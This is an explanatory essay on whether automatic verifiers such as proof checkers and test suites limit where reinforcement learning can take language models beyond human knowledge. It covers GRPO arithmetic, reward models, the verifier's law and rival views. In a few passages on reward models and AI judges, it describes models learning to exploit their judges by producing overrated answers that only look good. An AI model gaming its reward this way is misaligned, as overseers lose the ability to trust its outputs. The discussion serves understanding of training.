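# Automatic verifiers as a limit on where reinforcement learning can exceed human knowledge

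## Background: how models learn from people and from checked results

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, get part of their ability this way. They get the rest from pretraining, in which they learn to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text. Because reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, it could in principle reward an answer that no person has ever written, provided that someone or something can tell that the answer is good.

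### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the calculation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appear. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to minimise the negative logarithm of that product. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty for "Paris" is about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. People don't need to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

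Models acquire a lot of knowledge and skill as a by-product of learning to predict text. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook is easier for a system that has learned some chemistry, and Liu and colleagues list factual knowledge and reasoning among the things that models acquire at this stage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. This is an insider's interpretation, not an experimental result, but pretraining is still improving. Using prediction errors that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.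 The test text was OpenAI's own code, so the figure doesn't show how much better the models have become at predicting other kinds of text, such as diplomatic history.

A base model is the model that pretraining produces, before any further training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how one is made, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage. The institute trained its base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. For the larger model, the base stages took about 47 days and everything afterwards about nine. The additional 100 billion tokens included sample instructions and written-out reasoning, so even a base model has usually been trained on more than ordinary human documents.

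A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or ability it already has, as opposed to teaching it something new. The simplest way to do this is to change the prompt. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that a phrase like "Let's think step by step" leads models to write out intermediate steps and do substantially better on complex tasks. The phrase contains no mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Training can also elicit ability, but it is then harder to distinguish elicitation from learning, because a model that improves after training may have learned something new or may only have become reliable at something it used to manage occasionally.

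Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* roughly estimates how much the later stages of training contribute. It compares open-weight reasoning models (those whose parameters anyone can download) whose base versions predicted text equally well. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the leading open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the recent progress in these models may come from outside pretraining. The estimate cannot separate teaching from elicitation, and Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the leading laboratories' closed models.

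### One step of reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a training recipe whose central idea is to compare a model's answers to the same problem with one another. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls it the "workhorse" of current training on checkable reasoning.

For example, a model might receive a competition problem whose answer is 42 and write eight separate answers, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A checking program compares each final answer with the stored answer, 42, and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. In this example, two of the eight are right.

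The group's average score is then 2/8, or 0.25. The procedure subtracts this average from every score, which gives +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then divides by the standard deviation of the eight scores, which measures their spread and here is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.43. The results, called advantages, are about +1.73 for a right answer and about −0.58 for a wrong one. The advantages add up to zero across the group, and an answer's advantage is positive only if its score is above the group's average.

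Finally, the procedure adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of the two right answers become somewhat more probable in their contexts, and the tokens of the six wrong answers somewhat less. The shift stays small because the procedure limits how much any single update can gain from changing a probability, and often penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Afterward, the kind of reasoning that led to 42 is slightly more likely on similar problems. The process then repeats with other problems.

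The checker in this example gives an outcome reward, meaning it scores only the final answer, regardless of the steps that led to it. If an attempt reaches the right answer despite an error that later cancels out, the update reinforces the error along with the rest of the attempt. A sound derivation counts as a failure if a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong.

The same arithmetic for other splits of eight answers shows where learning happens:

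| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

GRPO gives a correct answer more weight when correct answers are rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that this weight is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to correct ones. The extra weight is useful if a lone success was a real discovery, but it also reinforces lucky guesses.

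If none of the eight answers is right, every score is 0, so the average and every difference from it are also 0, and the model's parameters do not change. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that the size of the update is the standard deviation in the last column multiplied by a contrast between the right answers and the wrong ones. When the eight answers are all right or all wrong, there is no contrast and therefore no update. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, they put the share of groups of eight that produce no update at 44%. Some of these groups produce no update because the problem is too easy, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the learning signal therefore fades as a model masters its training problems.

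Hard problems matter more here than easy ones. If a model solves a problem once in twenty tries, all eight answers in a group fail about two times in three. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, they all fail more than 99% of the time. Larger groups help but take more computation. For the one-in-twenty problem, Bay and Yearick calculate that it takes 69 answers to get 95% of the signal that a very large group would give. Variants of GRPO drop the division by the standard deviation or discard groups whose answers all get the same score, but neither change lets the model learn from eight failures. This kind of training therefore depends on pretraining, because the model must sometimes succeed before training can make success more likely.

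A group of all-wrong answers gives no training signal when each answer is scored against the group average, but other ways of scoring can provide one. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the average with a fixed reference, so every answer in an all-wrong group scores −1 and the update makes all of them less likely. The paper proves that a small enough update of this kind raises the chance that at least one answer in a group succeeds. However, the update only steers the model away from wrong answers, and it works only if the model already has some chance of success. Giving partial credit or starting with easier problems can also provide a signal.

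Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration of this method. They took a base model and trained it on problems with checkable answers, skipping the usual stage of imitating example solutions. They reasoned that human examples cap a model's performance and keep it from exploring ways of reasoning that people do not use. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million scored answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, the share of problems the model solved in one try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score.

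### Where the score comes from

GRPO works the same way whoever or whatever hands out the scores. What the model learns to do depends heavily on them.

People can judge a model's answers by reading two and picking the better one, which Liu and colleagues note is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one of their examples, two systems were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check. The person preferred the second answer, perhaps because they knew the right name, or perhaps because the answer was fuller and more polite. The recorded preference does not distinguish between these reasons. People are also too slow to judge 5.3 million attempts at mathematics problems for one training run.

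Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The standard method assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new answers, and training a language model to produce answers that score highly is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preferences can also come from a language model. For helpfulness, DeepSeek had one of its own language models compare pairs of answers, and kept 66,000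 pairs.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model needs no reference answers and can be applied to anything its training covers, including open-ended conversation. But a reward model imitates somebody's judgment, and a model trained on its scores may find answers that it overrates. DeepSeek used preference scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training round, because longer training on them could lead its model to produce such overrated answers.

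An automatic verifier is a program that checks reliably, and with little computation, whether a result is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training that keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with such a program. The model being trained receives a fixed reward for a correct answer and no reward otherwise. The program may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference, or run code against a set of tests.

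Verifiers differ in how much a person has to know beforehand. Comparing a model's answer with a reference answer works only where a person already has the answer, so it can train a model to solve problems but cannot confirm a result that nobody knew. The author of a test suite has to know what a program should do, but not how to write it. A proof checker requires even less knowledge. Lean, the one mathematicians use most, checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Somebody still has to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, but nobody needs to have seen a proof of it.

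### What it would mean to exceed human knowledge

People use the phrase "exceed human knowledge" for achievements of very different sizes. The most modest is doing what experts can already do, but faster or more cheaply. DeepSeek's exam result is an example, because every problem on the exam has a known solution that good contestants find. Such work can be worth a lot of money without adding to human knowledge.

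Beating the best experts is a stricter standard. The model's answers or decisions must be better than those of the best people alive on the same task. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, met this standard. Showing that a model has met it requires a comparison that both sides accept, such as the result of a game, but not an explanation. A program can win for years without giving people any new idea they could put into words.

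Models can also help find what nobody knew. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers.

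This case is about as clear as they come, but it has limits as evidence. Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades, so only the proof was new. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages before Alpöge dismissed it as slop, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. For now, people know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. People might also have found a proof without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it in late November. The proof alone also cannot show how much of Claude's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

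People who hope for better-than-human judgment in strategy, forecasting or ethics mostly mean decisions, probabilities or moral advice better than the best experts could give. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning can train a model to that level when no program can check its answers at the time it gives them. One view is that it mostly cannot, so a model would have to acquire such judgment in pretraining, and reinforcement learning would mainly elicit it. If that view is wrong, imperfect scores or skills that carry over from mathematics and code must be able to provide much of what a verifier would.

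## The case that automatic verifiers set the limit

The verifier-limit view is the claim that reinforcement learning exceeds human knowledge mainly where automatic verifiers exist. Several researchers have argued for parts of it, and some of them would not go as far as its conclusion. Put together, their arguments run like this:

1. Reinforcement learning can teach a model only those differences between answers that change the score.
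2. To take a model past the best people, the score has to be right about answers that no person would have given. It also has to stay right over millions of attempts by a model that training is pushing to score higher.
3. Automatic verifiers can do this, but only formal domains have them: mathematics with a proof checker, software with tests, games with rules.
4. Everywhere else the score depends on human judgment, either directly or through a reward model or an AI judge, and training can't take a model past what its judge can tell apart.
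5. Whatever reinforcement learning can't teach has to come from pretraining, from imitating people, or from skills that happen to carry over from other training.

On this view, if better-than-human judgment in strategy, forecasting or ethics exists anywhere, it must mostly be in the pretrained model already, and the remaining work is to elicit it.

### What training needs from a task

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku can take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei gives no unit for either quantity, so "proportional" is loose, but he breaks verifiability into five properties.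 DeepSeek's training run, with 10,400 steps of 512 scored answers each, helps show how each property affects training.

- Objective truth means that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Where graders disagree, one rewards an answer that another penalizes, and the updates partly cancel.
- Fast checking means a few seconds per solution. The model can't take its next step until the scores arrive, so if they took a day, DeepSeek's run would have lasted 28 years.
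- Scalable checking means checking many solutions at once. If each check took five seconds and the checks ran one after another, the run would have spent 308 days on checking. With 512 checks at a time, it would have spent 14 hours.
- Low noise means that the score follows the true quality of the solution closely. Suppose one attempt in 100 is right and the checker makes a mistake 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 9 of the 10 right ones and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so about 92% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. Right answers still gain on average, because the checker accepts them more often, but learning is slow. If the checker's mistakes follow a pattern, the model may learn the pattern instead.
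- Continuous reward means that the score can rank many solutions to the same problem. With graded scores, GRPO can learn even from eight failures, because the least bad of them gets a positive advantage.

Wei's example of a task with all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on this problem by proposing solutions and testing them. Every valid arrangement gives an outer hexagon of a definite size, so a program can rank any two arrangements instantly.

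As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few benchmarks that are hard to check, so the results don't show how much worse AI does on hard-to-check tasks.

People can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests. But Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without the key, checking a competition answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, so a model trained on problems with keys still has to generalize to problems without them. A written checker doesn't have this weakness, and it may also be easier to produce. *ReSyn* (2026) compared training on answers a language model worked out with training on checking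 programs the model wrote. Accuracy rose faster with the checking programs, presumably because the model only had to state the rules for a right answer, not find one.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a shorter list in *Verifiability*. For him, what matters is how far an AI can practise a task, and the practice environment has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable. Efficient means that the model can make many attempts, and rewardable means that an automated process can score any of them. Both overlap with Wei's list. Resettable, which Wei leaves out, means that the model can start again from the same position, as it can in chess but not in a corporate merger. GRPO relies on this when it compares several answers to one problem.

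When a task fails these tests, Karpathy writes, ability "has to fall out from neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed", or come from weaker methods such as imitation. Karpathy expects AI to progress fast on verifiable tasks, possibly beyond the top experts, and to lag on creative and strategic ones. This is a prediction about speed, though. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach's report on a later talk, says Karpathy thinks AI can eventually automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the order. To conclude that there is a limit and not just slower progress, one must also show that human judges hold a model back.

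Checkability isn't sufficient either. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, but its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it tried, all of them in mathematics, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). On a much smaller scale, Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 tasks on diagnosing failed training runs, with a program to grade the answers. After a model had learned from demonstrations, 60 steps of GRPO added 0.22 points on familiar kinds of task (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones. Sixty steps is a short run, but the model's remaining errors were mostly the same in every attempt, so comparing its attempts gave it little to learn from, however accurate the grader.

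### Why human judges might hold a model back

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes the most direct case that automatic verifiers set the limit. It defines a verifier by three conditions: its acceptances track the truth, running it takes far fewer resources than producing an answer, and a model that trains against it can't systematically earn reward for false claims. By this definition, verifiers exist today only for formal domains. Human raters, reward models and AI judges all fail the last condition if a model trains against them hard enough, so the model "cannot climb above the discrimination ability of its judge".

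Suppose, for example, that a model writes two plans for a company, and one is better in a way that no rater notices. Raters will choose each plan about half the time, the reward model will learn to score them equally, and training won't favour the better one. If raters share a mistaken belief about business, they will choose the worse plan more often, and training will make the model more likely to write plans like it.

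Human ratings limit a model to what people can recognise as good, which may be well above what they can produce. Plenty of people who couldn't write a good novel can tell a good one from a bad one, and an expert may recognise an excellent plan that they couldn't have thought of. So human ratings could take a model past the best human work. The view that automatic verifiers set the limit holds in strategy or ethics only if people are also poor at recognising answers better than their own.

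A calculation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* suggests that the kind of mistakes a judge makes also matters. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and a judge picks the best of N answers using scores that have a correlation of ρ with true quality. The expected gain is then ρ times a perfect judge's. With 4,096 answers, a perfect judge's choice is on average about 3.6 standard deviations better than a typical answer. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 gets about 1.8, and the paper's simulation gives almost exactly the same result. Under these assumptions there is no ceiling, because more answers keep improving the result, though half as fast for this judge as for a perfect one. A ceiling appears when the judge's mistakes aren't random, so that the highest-scoring answers are increasingly ones the judge overrates.

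If human judges hold models back, elicitation becomes the main hope. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues assume that good human supervision is difficult or impossible to get for superhuman abilities, and train a model on labels that it generates itself. But when Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods against three realistic difficulties in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, none reliably did well.

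### Why reinforcement learning seems to add nothing, and helps anyway

In theory, it is unclear why reinforcement learning from human preferences should use a reward model instead of fitting the language model directly to people's recorded choices between pairs of answers. No new human judgment enters the process after those choices are made, and the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. The solution to this puzzle bears on how much the lack of a verifier matters.

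Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two routes end at the same model if the optimization is perfect and the reward models and language models are equally flexible, so that every reward function on one side matches a language model on the other. For a given reward function, the model that best balances high reward against variety gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, that answer is e, or about 2.7, times as probable, so the model picks it 73% of the time when choosing between the two. The standard formula for how often people would prefer that answer also gives 73%. Because this figure can be calculated from either the difference between the rewards or the ratio between the probabilities, fitting the rewards amounts to fitting the probabilities.

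In practice the longer route, through reinforcement learning, works better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize text by both routes, using the same starting model, preference data and optimization method. In the reinforcement-learning route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. This route's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the lead stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data.

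They tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of texts made almost no difference, for example, so the advantage didn't seem to come from extra practice. The explanation their tests didn't rule out was a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. In a maze, you can learn what counts as success from a few routes that reach the exit without going through a wall, but to learn the solution directly from examples, you need to know which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so they can learn a decent verifier from data that would be insufficient to teach the skill itself. Reinforcement learning adds no information, but it rules out many bad candidates by searching only among models that would score well under some simple verifier.

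If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear without the gap. When Swamy and colleagues cut the task down to two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, the advantage shrank to around one percentage point. They also tried a score that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written summary. A judge would have to know that human summary to give the right score, and anyone who knew it could copy it. With this score, reinforcement learning gave no advantage. These are small experiments with modest models on one kind of task, but their results could easily have contradicted the theory.

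Theory also suggests why learning to judge takes less data. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) restates a theorem about learning from experts who solve problems in different ways. The shortfall of a model that imitates them shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of examples, while a learned verifier's error can shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples. With 100 times as much data, the imitator's shortfall would shrink at most tenfold, and the verifier's error could shrink up to about a hundredfold.

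This evidence partly supports the verifier-limit view, because it suggests that training on human preferences can only work out what those preferences imply. But it also counts against the view, because reinforcement learning helped with summarization, which has no automatic verifier. It needed a task where judging is easier than doing, and many tasks without verifiers may be like that.

The puzzle arises because the reward model was trained only on a fixed set of human choices. But a proof checker that runs during training keeps giving correct verdicts on new attempts, which the original data did not contain. That seems a better reason to treat automatic verifiers as special than the general claim that checking is easy.

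The gap may also differ between kinds of task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual gaps (recognising a name you couldn't recall), computational gaps (checking a solution you couldn't find) and aesthetic gaps (recognising great prose you couldn't write). To study the factual kind, they taught eight open models made-up facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, so a model may contain some knowledge that its own answers don't reveal. But when the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer while still accepting both the old and new answers as correct, so their recognition was not reliable. Judgments about strategy and ethics are probably closer to the aesthetic kind, where it is hardest to measure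 whether the judge is right.

### Is checking really easier than finding?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people get the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one from a biased sample. Computer scientists usually discuss the idea in connection with NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth says it is much less impressive to claim that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

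His counterexample is computer programs that eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. A commenter's less exotic example is the product of two large primes. Anyone can multiply them, but it is very hard to confirm from the result alone that it is the product of exactly two primes.

The main reply in the comments is that a judge doesn't have to handle every case. If you ask for a program that stops and get one you can't understand, you can ask for a clearer one. Similarly, you can easily check that a pile of sand is more than six inches tall if you're allowed to reject one that is 6.0000001 inches tall and ask for a bigger one. Lean already works like this. It checks a proof that the model has to supply, instead of deciding for itself whether a statement is true, which can be hopeless.

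The discussion then turns to cases where someone is trying to fool the judge. One commenter suggests that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. The counterargument is that a security hole may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once pointed out, so AI systems could find the holes and people could confirm them. Another commenter objects that this still wouldn't show that there are no holes, which was the original question.

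I think both sides are right about different claims, and the difference matters for training.

It is often easy to confirm that a proof or a security hole exists once someone has found it, but much harder to confirm that no problem exists, as the claim "this strategy has no serious flaw" requires. Training also favours whatever answers the judge accepts, including ones that only look good, which is what the sceptics worry about. Wentworth's objection therefore does little to weaken the verifier-limit view in mathematics, where a judge can insist on a proof, and it makes the view more plausible elsewhere. Wei also accepts that some solutions are harder to verify than to propose. For example, proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

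P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. Fortnow's example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does at once, but nobody knows an efficient way to find such a group. Most researchers expect the answer to P versus NP to be no, but the question is still open. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November 2026. That result doesn't settle P versus NP itself.

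The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a more specific guess about how hard it must be to find a solution. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that a certain kind of logical formula is true. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm would show that P = NP only if this exponent grew like log n, which is much slower.

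The refutation changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The refutation removes one estimate of the minimum gap between checking a solution and finding one, but it doesn't close the gap. The verifier-limit argument never depended on that estimate, because it concerns what neural networks can learn from realistic amounts of data, whereas these results concern the hardest possible cases.

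A proof that P = NP would, in theory, give an efficient way to find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Even this method would not help with ethics, because it needs a checker to search against and ethics has none. It would therefore widen the lead of mathematics over subjects that have no checker.

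### Three reasons a domain lacks a verifier

Forecasting, strategy and ethics all lack automatic verifiers, but for different reasons, and the differences affect what anyone could do about it.

Anyone can grade a forecast of next year's inflation, but only once the figures are out. Old forecasting questions can therefore serve as training problems with an answer key, provided the model doesn't already know what happened. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes training on questions that had resolved before the test questions opened.

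In strategy, nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Suppose a company enters a new market and loses money. It might have lost more by staying out, if a competitor had taken the market and then gone after its existing customers. Waiting won't settle the question, because the company takes only one of the two courses. A game program can go back and try the other move, which is what Karpathy's "resettable" condition requires.

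In ethics, people dispute the standard, so two people can agree on every fact about a case, including how each option would turn out, and still disagree about what someone should do. Swamy and colleagues point out that when raters have diverse views, their combined preferences may not fit any single set of scores. For example, suppose one rater ranks three pieces of advice A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. The best it can do is give all three the same score, and then the model being trained learns nothing from the raters' choices.

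A single decision can have all of these problems. The results of a foreign policy may take decades to appear, nobody sees what a different policy would have done, and people disagree about which results were good.

The ratings below compare tasks on Wei's five properties. They are approximate, except for the hexagon problem, which Wei himself gives full marks.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward |
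|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a given theorem in Lean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast whether an event will happen within a year | Yes | No | Yes, for past questions | Partly | Yes |
| Decide whether a company should enter a market | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Advise someone whether to break a promise to protect a friend | No | No | No | No | No |

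The Lean proof loses a mark because a proof either passes or fails, so a nearly correct one gets no credit. Forecasting gets only "partly" for noise because a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 60% will still outscore one who says 70% three times out of ten, though over hundreds of questions the luck mostly averages out. People at the company may agree that they want profit but disagree about over what period and at what risk, and profit depends on much besides the decision.

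An AI judge would change the last two rows. It could score thousands of business plans or pieces of moral advice in minutes, on a scale from 1 to 100, so verification would become fast, scalable and continuous for both tasks. They would then look more trainable on Wei's list, but a random-number generator would have the same effect. The AI judge is better than a random-number generator only to the extent that its scores follow real quality, which is the hardest thing to find out in these two tasks.

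## Four rival views and the questions that divide them

Opponents of the verifier-limit view reject different parts of it, and some disagree with each other more than with the view itself. Some think developers can build a good enough reward for almost any task. Others expect reasoning learned on mathematics and code to carry over to everything else, so most tasks won't need their own reward. Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches a language model much even when the checker is perfect, and others doubt that pretraining gives a model any better-than-human judgment to elicit.

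### Rewards for almost any task

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, accept much of the verifier-limit view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that human ratings of an agent's actions usually impose an "impenetrable ceiling", because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters underappreciate. But they deny that only formal domains offer anything better than human ratings. An agent that acts in the world can learn from the consequences of its actions, and they call a score based on those consequences a grounded reward.

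Their example of a cake shows that a grounded reward can still come from a person. An expert who predicts from the recipe that a cake will be good is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence. If a model trains on the expert's verdicts, the expert's mistakes about baking limit what it can learn. The eater doesn't need to know anything about baking, so a recipe that every expert would reject can still earn a high reward.

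Silver and Sutton list more than twenty possible signals, including profit, exam results, crop yields and energy consumption. A single signal rarely captures what a user wants, so they suggest a second neural network that combines many signals into one reward. If the user's goal is to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's occasional reports of satisfaction would adjust the network, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning from measurements. They admit that the reward may still not match what people want.

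Silver and Sutton's best precedent is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But a proof checker is the kind of verifier that the verifier-limit view says training needs. AlphaProof shows that a system can generate far more data from its own experience than it started with from people, but not whether profit or heart rate could replace the checker. Silver and Sutton also concede that getting results from the physical world is slow. A drug trial, for example, can't be finished overnight.

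For strategy, they would have the agent learn a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions. A company could then compare entering a market with staying out, but the comparison would be only as good as the model's predictions. Ethics is harder still. Their list includes pleasure, pain and income, but people disagree about how much each should count.

Researchers who train on rubrics, or written grading criteria, accept that the score will depend on judgment, but think such judgment can teach much more than the verifier-limit view allows. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each question. In one version, an essential item has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. An AI judge decides which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the combined weight of those items divided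 by the total weight of the checklist. If a medical question has two essential items, one important and one optional, an answer that misses only the important one gets 2.3/3, or about 0.77.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of this formula, in which the only item on the checklist is whether the answer matches the known answer. On their account, mathematics and medicine differ in how many things a grader has to check and how strictly, with no sharp border between them. But checks that fit the same formula can differ in reliability. A program can compare two numbers without error, whereas an AI judge may be wrong about whether an answer explains a risk clearly. The best checklists also drew on reference answers, which stood in for expert supervision, so the method may be better at spreading expert knowledge than at exceeding it.

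Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, try to do without the experts. They argue that even in fiction, a model can recognise a compelling story more easily than it can write one, because writing requires searching through a vast number of possible texts and judging doesn't. They give a measurable definition of the generation-verification gap. A model writes several answers and picks the one it judges best. If its picks are better on average than its typical answers, it has a gap, and its own judgments can serve as a reward.

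In their method, a frozen copy of the starting model compares stories two at a time on one criterion, such as originality. A story that beats five of its seven rivals scores 5/7 on that criterion. Every 100 steps they add a new criterion and give it half the total weight, so that the model has less time to learn tricks that exploit any one criterion. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's about 70% of the time, but the original is a small model, and good novelists would be a much harder comparison.

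### Skills that carry over

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the laboratories already see "substantial generalization" from tasks they can verify to tasks they can't. The verifier-limit view also allows for some carry-over but treats it as luck, whereas Amodei expects it to produce most of the gains on tasks that can't be verified. On his view, training needs a reliable score in some domains, but not in every domain where the model ends up good.

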